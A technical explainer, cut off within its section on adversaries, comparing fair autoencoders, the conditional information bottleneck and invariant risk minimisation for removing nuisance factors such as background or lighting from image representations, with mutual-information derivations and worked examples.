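# Learning image features that ignore known nuisance factors: fair autoencoders, information bottlenecks and invariant risk minimisation compared

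## Nuisance factors and the three kinds of independence

Invariant representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to train classifiers whose predictions stay the same when something irrelevant about the input changes. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and predicts a label y, such as the name of the animal in it. The light, the camera and the ground under the animal are nuisance factors because they vary between photographs but have no bearing on the label. Work on removing nuisance factors comes partly from computer vision, where the factor may be a camera or an image style, and partly from research on fairness, where it may be a person's sex or race.

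The usual example is an animal photographed against an unusual background. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a collection of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network trained on these photographs fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it has learned to tell green landscapes from beige ones. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, found a similar problem when they tested a commercial image-tagging service on photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. For cows at the seaside, its top five labels included "water" and "beach", and in one case "mammal", but never "cow".

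The methods compared here split the network in two. An encoder turns the image x into a vector of numbers z, called the representation, and a smaller classifier predicts y from z. Ordinary training adjusts both parts to minimise the average error over all the training examples pooled together:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the whole network and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The name for this is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Nothing in the average distinguishes the shape of a cow from the grass beneath it, and if grass lowers the error, training will make use of grass.

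The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues apply the term to any correlation that we do not expect to hold in future as it held in the past. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the correlation is non-causal. Under either definition, the problem starts with a distribution shift, in which the joint distribution of x and y differs between the training data and the data met later. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) divides such a shift into covariate shift, a change in which inputs appear, and concept shift, a change in how the label depends on the input. A clear photograph of a cow on a beach shows a cow in either data set, so an increase in beach photographs is only a covariate shift. But if the encoder keeps only the colour of the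 ground, sand that indicated a camel in training now often indicates a cow, and the classifier that takes z as input faces a concept shift that the encoder created.

### How much the background still matters

Beery and colleagues measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine locations absent from the training data, although the species were the same. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but slightly increased the ratio between them.

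Models have grown much larger since 2018. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public vision-language models, which label a picture by finding the caption that fits it best. In one of their benchmarks, UrbanCars, each image shows a city or country car pasted onto a city or country background, next to a city object such as a traffic light or a country object such as a cow. The score is the accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations. Across the 194 models, the rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, and 0.05 on UrbanCars. When two models differed only in size, the larger one scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, though the UrbanCars comparisons split almost evenly between gains and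 losses. The size of the training data correlated more strongly with UrbanCars accuracy, at 0.41, and models trained on carefully filtered data tended to do better than those trained on raw web data.

A model can score badly on these benchmarks for reasons unrelated to the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examines an earlier benchmark of animals on unusual backgrounds and finds that most failures are confusions between closely similar classes, which may have nothing to do with the background. UrbanCars has the same problem to a lesser extent, since a model that calls nearly every car a city car also scores badly on its worst combination, whatever is behind the car. The composed images at least vary the background in a controlled way. The evidence as a whole supports the modest claim that scale has not eliminated reliance on context.

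### Nuisance labels and environment labels

To remove a factor from z, a training method needs some information about it, and that information comes in two forms.

A nuisance label, written s, records the value of a known factor for each image, such as whether an animal stands on grass or a face is lit from the left. Someone has to name the factor in advance and label every training image. An environment label, written e, only identifies the group that an image came from, such as a country, a hospital or a camera. Beery and colleagues list six nuisance factors in camera-trap pictures, including poor illumination, motion blur and animals half hidden by bushes. A recorded value for any of these would be an s, while the camera's location is an e. Pictures from one location may be darker and show thicker bushes and more bobcats, but the location label doesn't specify which of these differences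 a classifier should ignore.

Environment labels are often easy to get, because data usually arrive in batches, but they are also easy to destroy. The handwritten digits in the original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the creators of MNIST, the popular version of this collection, shuffled the writers together so that the training and test sets would look alike, which discarded the information about what stays stable from writer to writer.

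"Invariant Risk Minimization" gives an example in which the environments are two countries. Green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% from the other. To calculate with this example, suppose that cows and camels are equally common in both countries, that camels stand on sand in the same proportions (80% and 90%), and that each country supplies half the pictures. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is then right for 85% of the pooled pictures. ERM would use this rule if shapes were hard to learn. Environment labels are meant to reveal that the rule is unreliable, because its accuracy differs between the two countries.

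### Mutual information and the three criteria

All the methods aim at some form of statistical independence, and mutual information is the common measure of how far they fall short. It rests on entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits:

H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the label when cows and camels are equally common. H(y|s) is the average uncertainty about y that remains once s is known. The mutual information is the difference:

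I(y;s) = H(y) − H(y|s)

The mutual information I(y;s) is symmetric in y and s, never negative, and zero exactly when the two are independent. In the first country, guessing the animal from the ground is right 80% of the time. The remaining uncertainty H(y|s) is 0.72 bit, so the ground carries 0.28 bit of information about the animal. The conditional mutual information I(a;b|c) is the mutual information between a and b among examples with the same value of c, averaged over the values of c.

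Federici and colleagues sort the existing methods by which mutual information they try to drive to zero. Three of their criteria matter here.

| Criterion | Condition | In the animal photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | I(z;s) = 0 or I(z;e) = 0 | From z alone, nobody can tell grass pictures from sand pictures. |
| Sufficiency | I(y;e\|z) = 0 | Among pictures with the same z, the share of cows is equal in both countries. |
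| Separation | I(z;s\|y) = 0 or I(z;e\|y) = 0 | Among cows alone, z has the same distribution on grass as on sand. |

Fairness researchers call independence statistical or demographic parity, and they call separation equalised odds. Federici and colleagues use one symbol for the recorded variable in all the criteria, and note that researchers call it a domain or environment in one field and a protected attribute in the other. The formulas are the same whatever the variable is called, but the results can depend a great deal on which kind of variable is used.

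The worst possible encoder for the two countries keeps the ground and discards the animal. If the ground is recorded as s, z carries the full bit about s, so independence fails as badly as it can. If only the country is recorded, as e, independence holds, because half the pictures in each country show grass. A method that made z independent of the environment would therefore not rule out this encoder. Sufficiency does fail, because 80% of the grass pictures show cows in one country and 90% in the other. But the violation, I(y;e|z), is only 0.014 bit, and a method with only environment labels has no other signal from which to learn that grass is unreliable.

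All three conditions are defined on a distribution, but a training method can only evaluate them on the training data. A condition that holds in two countries may not hold in a third.

### An identity that links the criteria

The three criteria are not free of each other. The chain rule of mutual information states that what two variables jointly reveal about e equals what one of them reveals, plus what the other adds once the first is known. Applied to y and z, in either order, it gives

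I(e;y,z) = I(e;y) + I(e;z|y)

I(e;y,z) = I(e;z) + I(e;y|z)

The left-hand sides are the same, so

I(e;z|y) + I(e;y) = I(e;y|z) + I(e;z)

The violation of separation plus the dependence between environment and label equals the violation of sufficiency plus the violation of independence. This identity also holds with s in place of e. For the encoder that keeps only the ground, the values are 0.014 + 0 = 0.014 + 0.

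Suppose the label is independent of the environment, as in the two-country example, where cows make up half of each country's pictures. Then I(e;y) is zero, and because none of the remaining terms can be negative, separation holds exactly when sufficiency and independence both hold, as Federici and colleagues show.

If one country has more cows than the other, I(e;y) is positive. The right-hand side is then at least I(e;y), so no encoder can satisfy both independence and sufficiency, however it is trained. For example, an encoder that outputs the same vector for every picture satisfies independence and separation but violates sufficiency by exactly I(e;y). An encoder that outputs only the correct animal satisfies sufficiency and separation but violates independence by the same amount, because a picture of a cow is more likely to come from the country with more cows.

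Real collections are often of this second kind. In the camera-trap data, for example, each location has its own mix of species. Beery and colleagues trained the encoder to make locations hard to identify from z, which aims for independence from e, and saw no improvement over ordinary training. The identity may explain this, because when species mixes differ between locations, a z that is independent of location must violate sufficiency. Beery and colleagues did not test that explanation, and such training can fail for other reasons.

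### What independence costs

Independence also limits how much z can reveal about the label, even when there is only one environment. The derivation takes one line. Adding s to the variables that z may inform us about cannot lower the information, so

I(z;y) ≤ I(z;y,s) = I(z;s) + I(z;y|s)

If z is independent of s, the term I(z;s) is zero. What is left cannot exceed the uncertainty about y that remains given s, and therefore

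I(z;y) ≤ H(y|s)

*On Information Theoretic Fairness* (Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund, 2024) states this bound for exact independence. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Changizi and colleagues, 2025) extends it by allowing z to contain up to ε bits of information about s, which raises the upper bound to H(y|s) + ε.

In the first country, the worked example, the animal y and the ground s are balanced binary variables that agree 80% of the time, so H(y|s) is 0.72 bits. A representation independent of the ground can keep at most 0.72 bits of information about the animal, out of the 1 bit needed to identify it.

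The 2025 paper also gives a tighter bound, which is 0.4 bit for these numbers. An encoder that recognises both animal and ground without error can attain this bound with three outputs: "cow", "camel" and a blank. For the rare pictures, a cow on sand or a camel on grass, it always outputs the animal. For the common pictures, a cow on grass or a camel on sand, it outputs the animal one time in four, at random, and otherwise the blank. Among grass pictures, "camel" then appears 20% of the time, "cow" also 20% (a quarter of 80%), and the blank 60%. The sand pictures give the same three percentages, so the output is independent of the ground. The output identifies the animal in 40% of pictures and leaves cow and camel equally likely in the rest, so it carries 0.4 bit of information about the animal.

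A ceiling like the 0.72-bit one can be reached in other situations. Zamani and colleagues showed in 2024 that this happens when the label determines the nuisance and the representation has enough capacity. For example, if four animals are equally common, with cows and horses found only on grass and camels and lizards only on sand, the label carries 2 bits and the ceiling, H(y|s), is 1 bit. A z that takes one value for cows and camels and another for horses and lizards keeps exactly that 1 bit and reveals nothing about the ground.

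Removing the nuisance loses more information about the label when nuisance and label are more strongly correlated. If animal and ground agree 90% of the time, as in the second country, the ceiling falls to 0.47 bit and the attainable amount to 0.2 bit. If they always agree, both are zero. This is a problem because a strong correlation is also when removing the nuisance is most desirable.

An encoder that outputs the correct animal without ever using the ground still violates independence by 0.28 bit in the first country, because cows there mostly stand on grass. Allowing a leak of 0.28 bit raises the ceiling back to 0.72 + 0.28 = 1 bit. The same encoder satisfies separation, since its output for cows is always "cow", whether they stand on grass or sand. Independence may still be desirable for fairness, for example when the outcome should not differ between groups. The case for it is weaker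 when the goal is accuracy under a distribution shift, and Federici and colleagues note that enforcing it can even increase the test error.

Each of the three methods targets one of these criteria. The variational fair autoencoder and the conditional variational information bottleneck both target independence from a recorded nuisance, I(z;s) = 0, and the bottleneck adds an explicit penalty on I(z;s). Invariant risk minimisation uses environment labels and targets sufficiency, I(y;e|z) = 0, by looking for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. None of the three targets separation, which Federici and colleagues associate with methods that train an adversary to predict the environment from z and the true label together.

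## The variational fair autoencoder: recognising faces under changing light

The variational fair autoencoder (VFAE) is the oldest of the three methods. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015), Louizos, Swersky and colleagues designed it to remove one recorded factor, s, from the representation while keeping as much other information as possible. In their image experiment, the label y is the identity of the person in a photograph, and s is the direction of the light.

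### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder pairs the encoder with a decoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the image x from z. The image serves as its own target, so training needs no labels. In a variational autoencoder, or VAE, the encoder outputs a probability distribution q(z|x) instead of a single vector, usually a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each coordinate of z. Training maximises

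E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. Here it compares the encoder's output with a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, usually a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate.

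Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018) explain where the formula comes from in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*. Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability of each training image under the model, but computing it means summing over every possible z. The formula can never exceed log p(x), so it is called the evidence lower bound. It falls short of log p(x) by the divergence between q(z|x) and the exact distribution of z given x. To pass gradients through the random choice of z, the encoder computes z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, where ε is Gaussian noise from outside the network.

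The KL term works as a price on information. Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026), in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, recall a result of Hoffman and Johnson that splits its average over the data into two parts:

average KL = I(x;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where q(z) is the distribution of z over all images together. Information about x in z lowers the objective, so training should keep it only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it costs. The direction of the light passes this test easily, since it changes the brightness of large parts of a face. A plain VAE will therefore store it. *VJEPA* (2026) contains a formal version of this argument: if an observation consists of a signal and a nuisance, a representation that drops the nuisance is suboptimal for any objective based on reconstruction.

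### A decoder that receives the nuisance

The VFAE gives s to the decoder as a second input. In the simplest version, the model assumes that an image arises in two steps:

z ~ p(z), then x ~ p(x|z,s)

The prior p(z) is the same for every value of s, so z and s are independent in the model. The encoder also receives s, and the lower bound becomes

E[log p(x|z,s)] − KL(q(z|x,s) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(x|s)

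For a face, the decoder now receives the entry "light from the upper left" alongside z, and z only has to supply what the light direction leaves open. The chain rule of mutual information makes the incentive explicit. With s as an input to the encoder, the average KL term is

I(z;s) + I(z;x|s) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Any information about s in z raises I(z;s) and so lowers the objective, while the decoder gains nothing from a second copy of s.

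With unlimited networks and perfect training, z would be independent of s, but real networks fall well short of this. Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018), in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, tested the idea on MNIST, with the digit's class as the nuisance s, so that z should hold only the style of the handwriting. When neither the encoder nor the decoder received s, a classifier recovered the digit from z with 97.1% accuracy. Giving s to the decoder reduced this to 84.1%, and giving it to both reduced it to 75.1%, still far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues suspect that z still reveals the digit because optimisation is imperfect and the networks are limited in form.

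### Adding the label

The model so far does not use the label y. Louizos and colleagues warn that if y and s are correlated, the representation can be random or degenerate with respect to y. In the cows and camels example, a decoder that receives "grass" as s can already make a fair guess at the animal, so storing the animal in z improves the reconstruction less than it would without s. The reconstruction term also weights all pixels equally, so encoding a bank of clouds may reduce the error more than encoding a small cow.

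The repair is a second layer of hidden variables. The representation now has the name z₁, and the model generates it from the label and from another vector, z₂, which covers differences between pictures with the same label:

y ~ p(y) and z₂ ~ p(z₂), then z₁ ~ p(z₁|z₂,y), then x ~ p(x|z₁,s)

For a labelled image, the lower bound is, averaged over samples of z₁ and z₂,

log p(x|z₁,s) − KL(q(z₁|x,s) ‖ p(z₁|z₂,y)) − KL(q(z₂|z₁,y) ‖ p(z₂))

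The simple model penalises z₁ for departing from a single Gaussian at the origin. This model instead uses a Gaussian whose centre depends on the label, so the encoder can put each person's photographs in a separate region with little penalty.

A classifier q(y|z₁) also predicts the label from z₁, and the objective includes α·log q(y|z₁), where α weights correct classification. (The 2015 paper prints this term with a minus sign, which would reward mistakes. Botros and Tomczak, whose extension of the model appears below, print a plus.) For images without a label, the classifier's prediction replaces y, so the model can learn from partly labelled data. All the parts train together, because an encoder trained alone could discard information about the label before the classifier could influence it.

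### The maximum mean discrepancy penalty

Adding the label creates a new leak. If y and s are correlated in the data, a z₁ that predicts y also predicts s to some extent, whatever the prior assumes. Louizos and colleagues therefore penalise differences between the distributions q(z₁|s) for different values of s. Their measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For N₀ vectors z from one group and N₁ vectors z′ from another, it is

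MMD = (1/N₀²) Σ k(zₙ,zₘ) + (1/N₁²) Σ k(z′ₙ,z′ₘ) − (2/N₀N₁) Σ k(zₙ,z′ₘ)

where each sum runs over all pairs. The kernel k(a,b) = exp(−‖a−b‖²/γ) is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. With this kernel and unlimited data, the result is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

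The kernel can detect differences between groups whose means are equal. For example, if one group has its vectors at −1 and 1 on a line and the other has both at 0, a penalty on the difference in means would be zero. With γ = 1, the average similarity is 0.51 within the spread-out group, 1 within the other and 0.37 between them, so the MMD is 0.51 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.77.

The full objective is the lower bound with the classifier term, minus β times the MMD. When s has more than two values, as with five light directions, the penalty is the sum of the distances between each group and all the groups pooled.

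Computing every pair gets expensive, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch of images in each training step. The shortcut is to replace the kernel with D random features:

ψ(z) = √(2/D) · cos(√(2/γ)·zW + b)

The entries of the matrix W are random draws from a standard Gaussian, and those of b are uniform between 0 and 2π. The product ψ(a)·ψ(b) approximates k(a,b), so the squared distance between the two groups' average ψ approximates the MMD. The computation needed for this distance grows only linearly with batch size. Louizos and colleagues used 500 features.

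### Faces under five lights

The Extended Yale B data set contains photographs of 38 people under many positions of a single light source. Li, Swersky and Zemel (2014), in *Learning unbiased features*, sorted the photographs into five groups by the direction of the light: upper right, lower right, lower left, upper left and front. They trained on one photograph per person from each group, 190 in all, and tested on the other 2,000 or so. They used no validation set, and reported each model's best result on the test set to see how well it could perform. Louizos and colleagues used the same split, also without a validation set.

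*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* measures how much information about the lighting, s, remains in z₁ by training a linear classifier (logistic regression) and a nonlinear one (a random forest) to predict s from z₁.

| Representation | Light, random forest | Light, logistic regression | Identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pixels | 0.952 | 0.961 | 0.78 |
| Neural network with MMD (Li and colleagues) | not reported | not reported | 0.82 |
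| VFAE | 0.435 | 0.565 | 0.846 |
| Guessing among equal groups | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The VFAE removed much of the information about the light, but far from all of it. Logistic regression still found the right group nearly three times as often as guessing would, and the random forest more than twice as often. The true chance rate may be somewhat above 0.20, since neither paper gives the sizes of the five groups in the test set. If the groups are equal, the light direction s has an entropy of 2.32 bits. The accuracies can then be converted into bits with Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain s can be when a classifier is often right. The pixels contain at least 2.0 bits of information about s, and z₁ still contains at least 0.46, though a stronger classifier may find more.

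The small samples could be part of the reason. Tschannen and colleagues note that MMD needs roughly as many samples as the data have dimensions. Here z₁ has 50 dimensions, but each light group has 38 training photographs, about 20 of which appear in a batch of 100. The measured leak also depends on whether z₁ is a random sample from q(z₁|x,s) or its mean. Louizos and colleagues used a random sample because they found that the extra noise helped with invariance. Anyone with access to the means might therefore recover more information about the lighting.

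The rise in identity accuracy from 0.78 to 0.846 is about 130 more correct photographs out of 2,000. Louizos and colleagues attribute it to the removal of s. But the 0.78 comes from logistic regression on raw pixels and the 0.846 from a deep model, and no VFAE was trained without the penalty, so the effect of removing s can't be separated from the effect of changing the model. Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which their two-layer network scored 72% without an MMD penalty, 78% with a linear kernel and about 82% with a Gaussian one. The network without the penalty got every training photograph right, so the penalty probably helped by limiting overfitting to the light. Li and colleagues used the test set to choose settings, and Louizos and colleagues could have done the same, so all of these accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

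Yale B is also an easy case because every person appears exactly once under every light in the training set, which makes y and s independent. A model can therefore remove s without losing any information about y. *DISCO* (2025) uses the same collection for a harder test, in which the label is the pose of the face and a biased selection of photographs makes pose and light direction correlated.

### Product reviews

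Louizos and colleagues also tried the VFAE on a text problem in which s is an environment label. The task is to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. In each of twelve experiments, the model trained on labelled reviews from one category and unlabelled reviews from another, then predicted the labels in the unlabelled category.

The category was hard to recover from z₁. The random forest was right 53% to 56% of the time and logistic regression 56% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison method was a domain-adversarial network, which trains its features so that a second classifier cannot identify the category. The VFAE predicted the labels better in nine of the twelve experiments and was at most 0.7 points worse in the other three. Its average advantage was 2.1 points.

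Louizos and colleagues add that, on these data at least, removing all information about the domain does not guarantee better accuracy on y, and that two earlier groups had found the same. A word such as "readable" identifies book reviews and also expresses approval, so a representation that hides the category may have to lose some of the evidence of approval. The experiment provides little evidence about entirely new categories, because the model had already trained on unlabelled reviews from the test category.

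### Limits of the model

The encoder q(z₁|x,s) takes s as an input, so someone has to supply it for every new image. An applicant's sex is usually on file, but ordinary photographs come with no record of the light direction. An encoder can work without s, but removing it in the MNIST experiment by Wang and colleagues raised the recovery of the nuisance from 75.1% to 84.1%.

The model assumes that z and s are independent when images are generated, but this does not force the encoder's output to be independent of s. Bach and colleagues give an extreme example in which z is drawn from a Gaussian, the space is divided into ten regions of equal probability, and the region determines the class. Pooled over all classes, z is exactly Gaussian, so comparing it with the prior cannot reveal that z predicts the class perfectly. The VFAE's penalty could detect this because it treats each group separately.

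In practice the penalty removes only some of the information about s. Bach and colleagues trained models on MNIST whose "style" code should carry no information about the digit, so the digit is s here. A plain VAE matched the prior almost perfectly, but a linear classifier still recovered the digit from its code 87.4% of the time. In another model, which has a separate code for the digit, the digit could be recovered from the style code 100% of the time with no remedy and 46% of the time with a penalty like the VFAE's. Training against an adversary reduced this to 21%, where chance is 10%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

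The face experiment also does not test distribution shift. The same 38 people and five light directions appear in both training and testing. A face lit from behind would belong to none of the five groups, so there would be no correct value of s to give the encoder.

### Hierarchical, adversarial and split autoencoders

Wang and colleagues kept the autoencoder with s as an input to both networks but replaced the MMD penalty with an adversary. This adversary is a classifier that tries to predict s from z, while the encoder is trained to make it fail. As they raised the adversary's weight, its accuracy approached chance, and the lower bound fell only slightly. When the decoder did not receive s, the same adversarial training badly damaged the model, because z then had to contain s for the reconstruction but exclude it to defeat the adversary. They measured how much information about s remained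 in z using the same classifier the encoder had trained against, so a newly trained classifier might predict s more accurately.

Botros and Tomczak (2018), in *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder*, addressed a weakness of the VFAE's second layer. In the VFAE, z₂ depends on the image only through z₁, and such deep variables often collapse to the prior and carry no information. Their encoder computes z₂ directly from x, and a learned mixture of distributions replaces the fixed Gaussian prior. They also proposed a mutual-information penalty for data in which s is mostly missing. They tested the model on credit and census records rather than images. With s recorded for only 5% of the census records, their model predicted income with 82.3% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the VFAE with MMD. The gap between the average predictions for men and women was 4.9 points, compared with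 8.1 for the VFAE with MMD.

Another group of successors represents the nuisance factor separately. *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (2018) splits the representation in two and applies this method to the same face images, taken under five lighting conditions. Images rebuilt from one part preserve the person's identity but not the lighting, and those rebuilt from the other part do the reverse.

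*DIVA* (Ilse, Tomczak and colleagues, 2019) presents a domain-invariant variational autoencoder with three encoders, which produce separate vectors for the environment e, the label y and the remaining variation in the image. The prior for the environment vector depends on e, and the prior for the label vector depends on y. The decoder rebuilds the image from all three vectors. Classifying a test image requires only the label encoder and its classifier, so DIVA can handle images from an unknown environment.

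Ilse and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, training on five angles and testing on the sixth. DIVA averaged 97.2%, against 95.8% for the best of four other methods. It scored above 99% on the angles in the middle of the range, but only 93.5% at 0 degrees and 93.0% at 75. When the training data had no images at 60 degrees either, accuracy at 75 degrees fell to 73.8%. Adding unlabelled images at 60 degrees raised it to 80.6%. DIVA evidently interpolates between known environments much better than it extrapolates beyond them.

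A test on malaria diagnosis gave weaker support. The images show single blood cells from ten patients, and each patient counts as an environment because the colour of the stain differs between patients. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random infected cell above a random healthy one. On patients not seen in training, DIVA averaged 95.8%, a domain-adversarial network 95.4% and an ordinary network 95.2%. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are within the standard error. They had also chosen patients with similar shares of infected cells, which avoids the conflict between independence and sufficiency. Neither of their comparisons included the VFAE, so the experiments do not show whether it is better or worse than DIVA.

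### Image results from 2025 and 2026

The original method is still used. The "Fair VAE" in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), for example, is an autoencoder with an MMD penalty. Newer designs mostly address the case where label and nuisance are correlated, which they are not in Yale B. *CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the representation into four parts, which hold information about the label, the nuisance, what the two share, and everything else. A moustache, for example, is related both to a person's sex and to whether people label the face attractive. The shared part can hold this information, so the model does not have to discard it or leak it.

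Ma and colleagues compared CAD-VAE with six earlier autoencoders, but not with the VFAE, on two collections of faces, pictures of dogs and cats, and coloured digits. They measured fairness with the demographic parity gap and the equalised odds gap, which are differences in predictions between groups and correspond to independence and separation respectively. CAD-VAE had the smallest equalised odds gap on all four data sets and the highest accuracy on three, but it did not have the smallest demographic parity gap on any of them.

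On the CelebA faces, where the label is a smile and the nuisance is the person's sex, FairDisCo had the smallest demographic parity gap, 0.051, with 83.9% accuracy. CAD-VAE reached 92.3% accuracy with a gap of 0.112. This trade-off between accuracy and independence is expected if smiling and sex are correlated in the data. However, *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) found mixed performance for FairDisCo and three similar methods on faces and tabular data, so the rankings are not settled.

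## The conditional information bottleneck: hiding an attribute without an adversary

The information bottleneck keeps only what is needed to predict the label, whereas the VFAE preserves as much of the image as it can. The conditional version also penalises I(z;s) and, unlike the VFAE, does not require s for new images.

### The bottleneck without a nuisance label

Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999. The encoder should maximise

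I(z;y) − β·I(x;z)

where β sets the price of each bit that z holds about the input. Neither quantity can be computed exactly for images, so Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both with bounds that a neural network can optimise:

I(z;y) ≥ H(y) + E[log q(y|z)]

I(x;z) ≤ E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ r(z))]

The loss for one image is −log q(y|z) + β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ r(z)), where q(y|z) is a classifier and r(z) is a fixed Gaussian. This is the classification loss plus the KL term of a variational autoencoder, with no decoder.

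On MNIST this lowered the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. When β rose above about 0.01, the error increased sharply because z then held less than the log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. The best results came when the upper bound on the information in z was 10 to 100 bits. A good classifier may therefore still store far more than the label, including nuisance factors.

Alemi and colleagues point out that a user of the VFAE must specify what to ignore, while the bottleneck can discover irrelevant parts of the input. But it can only discover what is irrelevant in the training data. The grass under a cow helps to predict the label there, so the bottleneck may keep it despite the penalty for retaining information. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection for image styles, and *Information Bottleneck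 under Perfect Privacy* (2026) makes it for sensitive attributes.

The trained model may also use a less reliable feature when a better one is available. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) built a problem with two input numbers. The sign of one always matches the label, and the sign of the other matches it 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the reliable sign, which is one bit. The trained classifier used both numbers, so a small shift in the unreliable one could mislead it. Korshunova and colleagues could not tell whether the training procedure, the approximate objective or something else caused this.

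### A penalty on the nuisance

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, put a separate price on information about s. The chain rule, applied in both orders, gives

I(z;s) + I(z;x|s) = I(z;x) + I(z;s|x)

The last term is zero because the encoder computes z from x and independent noise, so s adds nothing once x is known. Therefore

I(z;s) = I(z;x) − I(z;x|s)

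The leak is everything z reveals about the image, minus what it would reveal to someone who already knew s.

Suppose that x consists of two independent fair bits, the nuisance s and another bit u.

| Representation | I(z;x) | I(z;x\|s) | I(z;s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z = u | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| z = s | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z = x | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A plain penalty on I(x;z) is the same for z = u and z = s. The new penalty is zero for z = u and one bit for both z = s and z = x, so keeping u alongside s doesn't increase it.

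To turn this into something trainable, write I(z;x|s) as H(x|s) − H(x|z,s). The second term is the uncertainty that remains when a decoder has both z and s and tries to rebuild x. A real decoder p(x|z,s) can only do worse than this, so

I(z;s) ≤ I(z;x) − H(x|s) + E[−log p(x|z,s)]

In the example, H(x|s) is 1 bit. With z = u, a perfect decoder has both bits and makes no error, so the bound is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. With z = s, it has to guess u, so the bound is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With z = x, the bound is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. In all three cases the bound equals the actual leak. A poor decoder that ignored z would give a bound of 1 for z = u, although nothing leaks. Poor decoders can make a leak look larger than it is, but never smaller. For photographs, H(x|s) is unknown, so training can lower the bound without anyone knowing its value.

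### Three networks and a pairwise approximation

The supervised method maximises I(z;y) − β·I(x;z) − λ·I(z;s). With the bounds in place and the constants dropped, this becomes

E[log p(y|z)] − (β + λ)·E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z))] + λ·E[log p(x|z,s)]

The conditional information bottleneck has three networks: an encoder q(z|x), a predictor p(y|z) and a decoder p(x|z,s). The weight λ appears in both the compression and reconstruction terms of the loss. Storing the bit u adds β + λ to the loss through compression but removes λ through better reconstruction, for a net increase of β. Storing s adds the full β + λ, because the decoder already has s. Storing information about the label also lowers the loss through the predictor.

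Only the decoder takes the nuisance factor s as an input. Prediction uses the encoder and the predictor but not the decoder, so after training the model can make predictions for new images whose s was never recorded.

The compression term contains q(z), the mixture of the encoder's outputs for all training images, and the divergence from such a mixture has no simple formula. Moyer and colleagues replace it with an average over pairs of images:

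KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z)) ≤ average over x′ of KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z|x′))

Each pair consists of two Gaussians, for which the divergence in one coordinate is

½·[ln(σ′²/σ²) + (σ² + (μ − μ′)²)/σ′² − 1]

A batch of 128 images has 16,384 such pairs, which matrix operations can handle quickly.

The approximation can be very loose. Take two equally likely images whose codes have variance 1 and means 10 apart. z can carry at most 1 bit of information about which image it came from, but the pairwise average is 25 nats, or about 36 bits. The penalty therefore also discourages placing codes further apart, even when the extra distance adds no information.

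### How a weak adversary misses a leak

Adversarial methods start from a different identity, I(z;s) = H(s) − H(s|z). They use the adversary's average log-loss to estimate H(s|z), and train the encoder to increase that loss. Because the loss is never below H(s|z), training minimises a lower bound on I(z;s), and a low value is only weak evidence that z contains little information about s.

For example, let z consist of two numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and let s be 1 when their signs agree. A linear adversary does no better than guessing, so the estimated leak is 0 bits even though z determines s completely. Training against this adversary therefore doesn't push the encoder to remove s.

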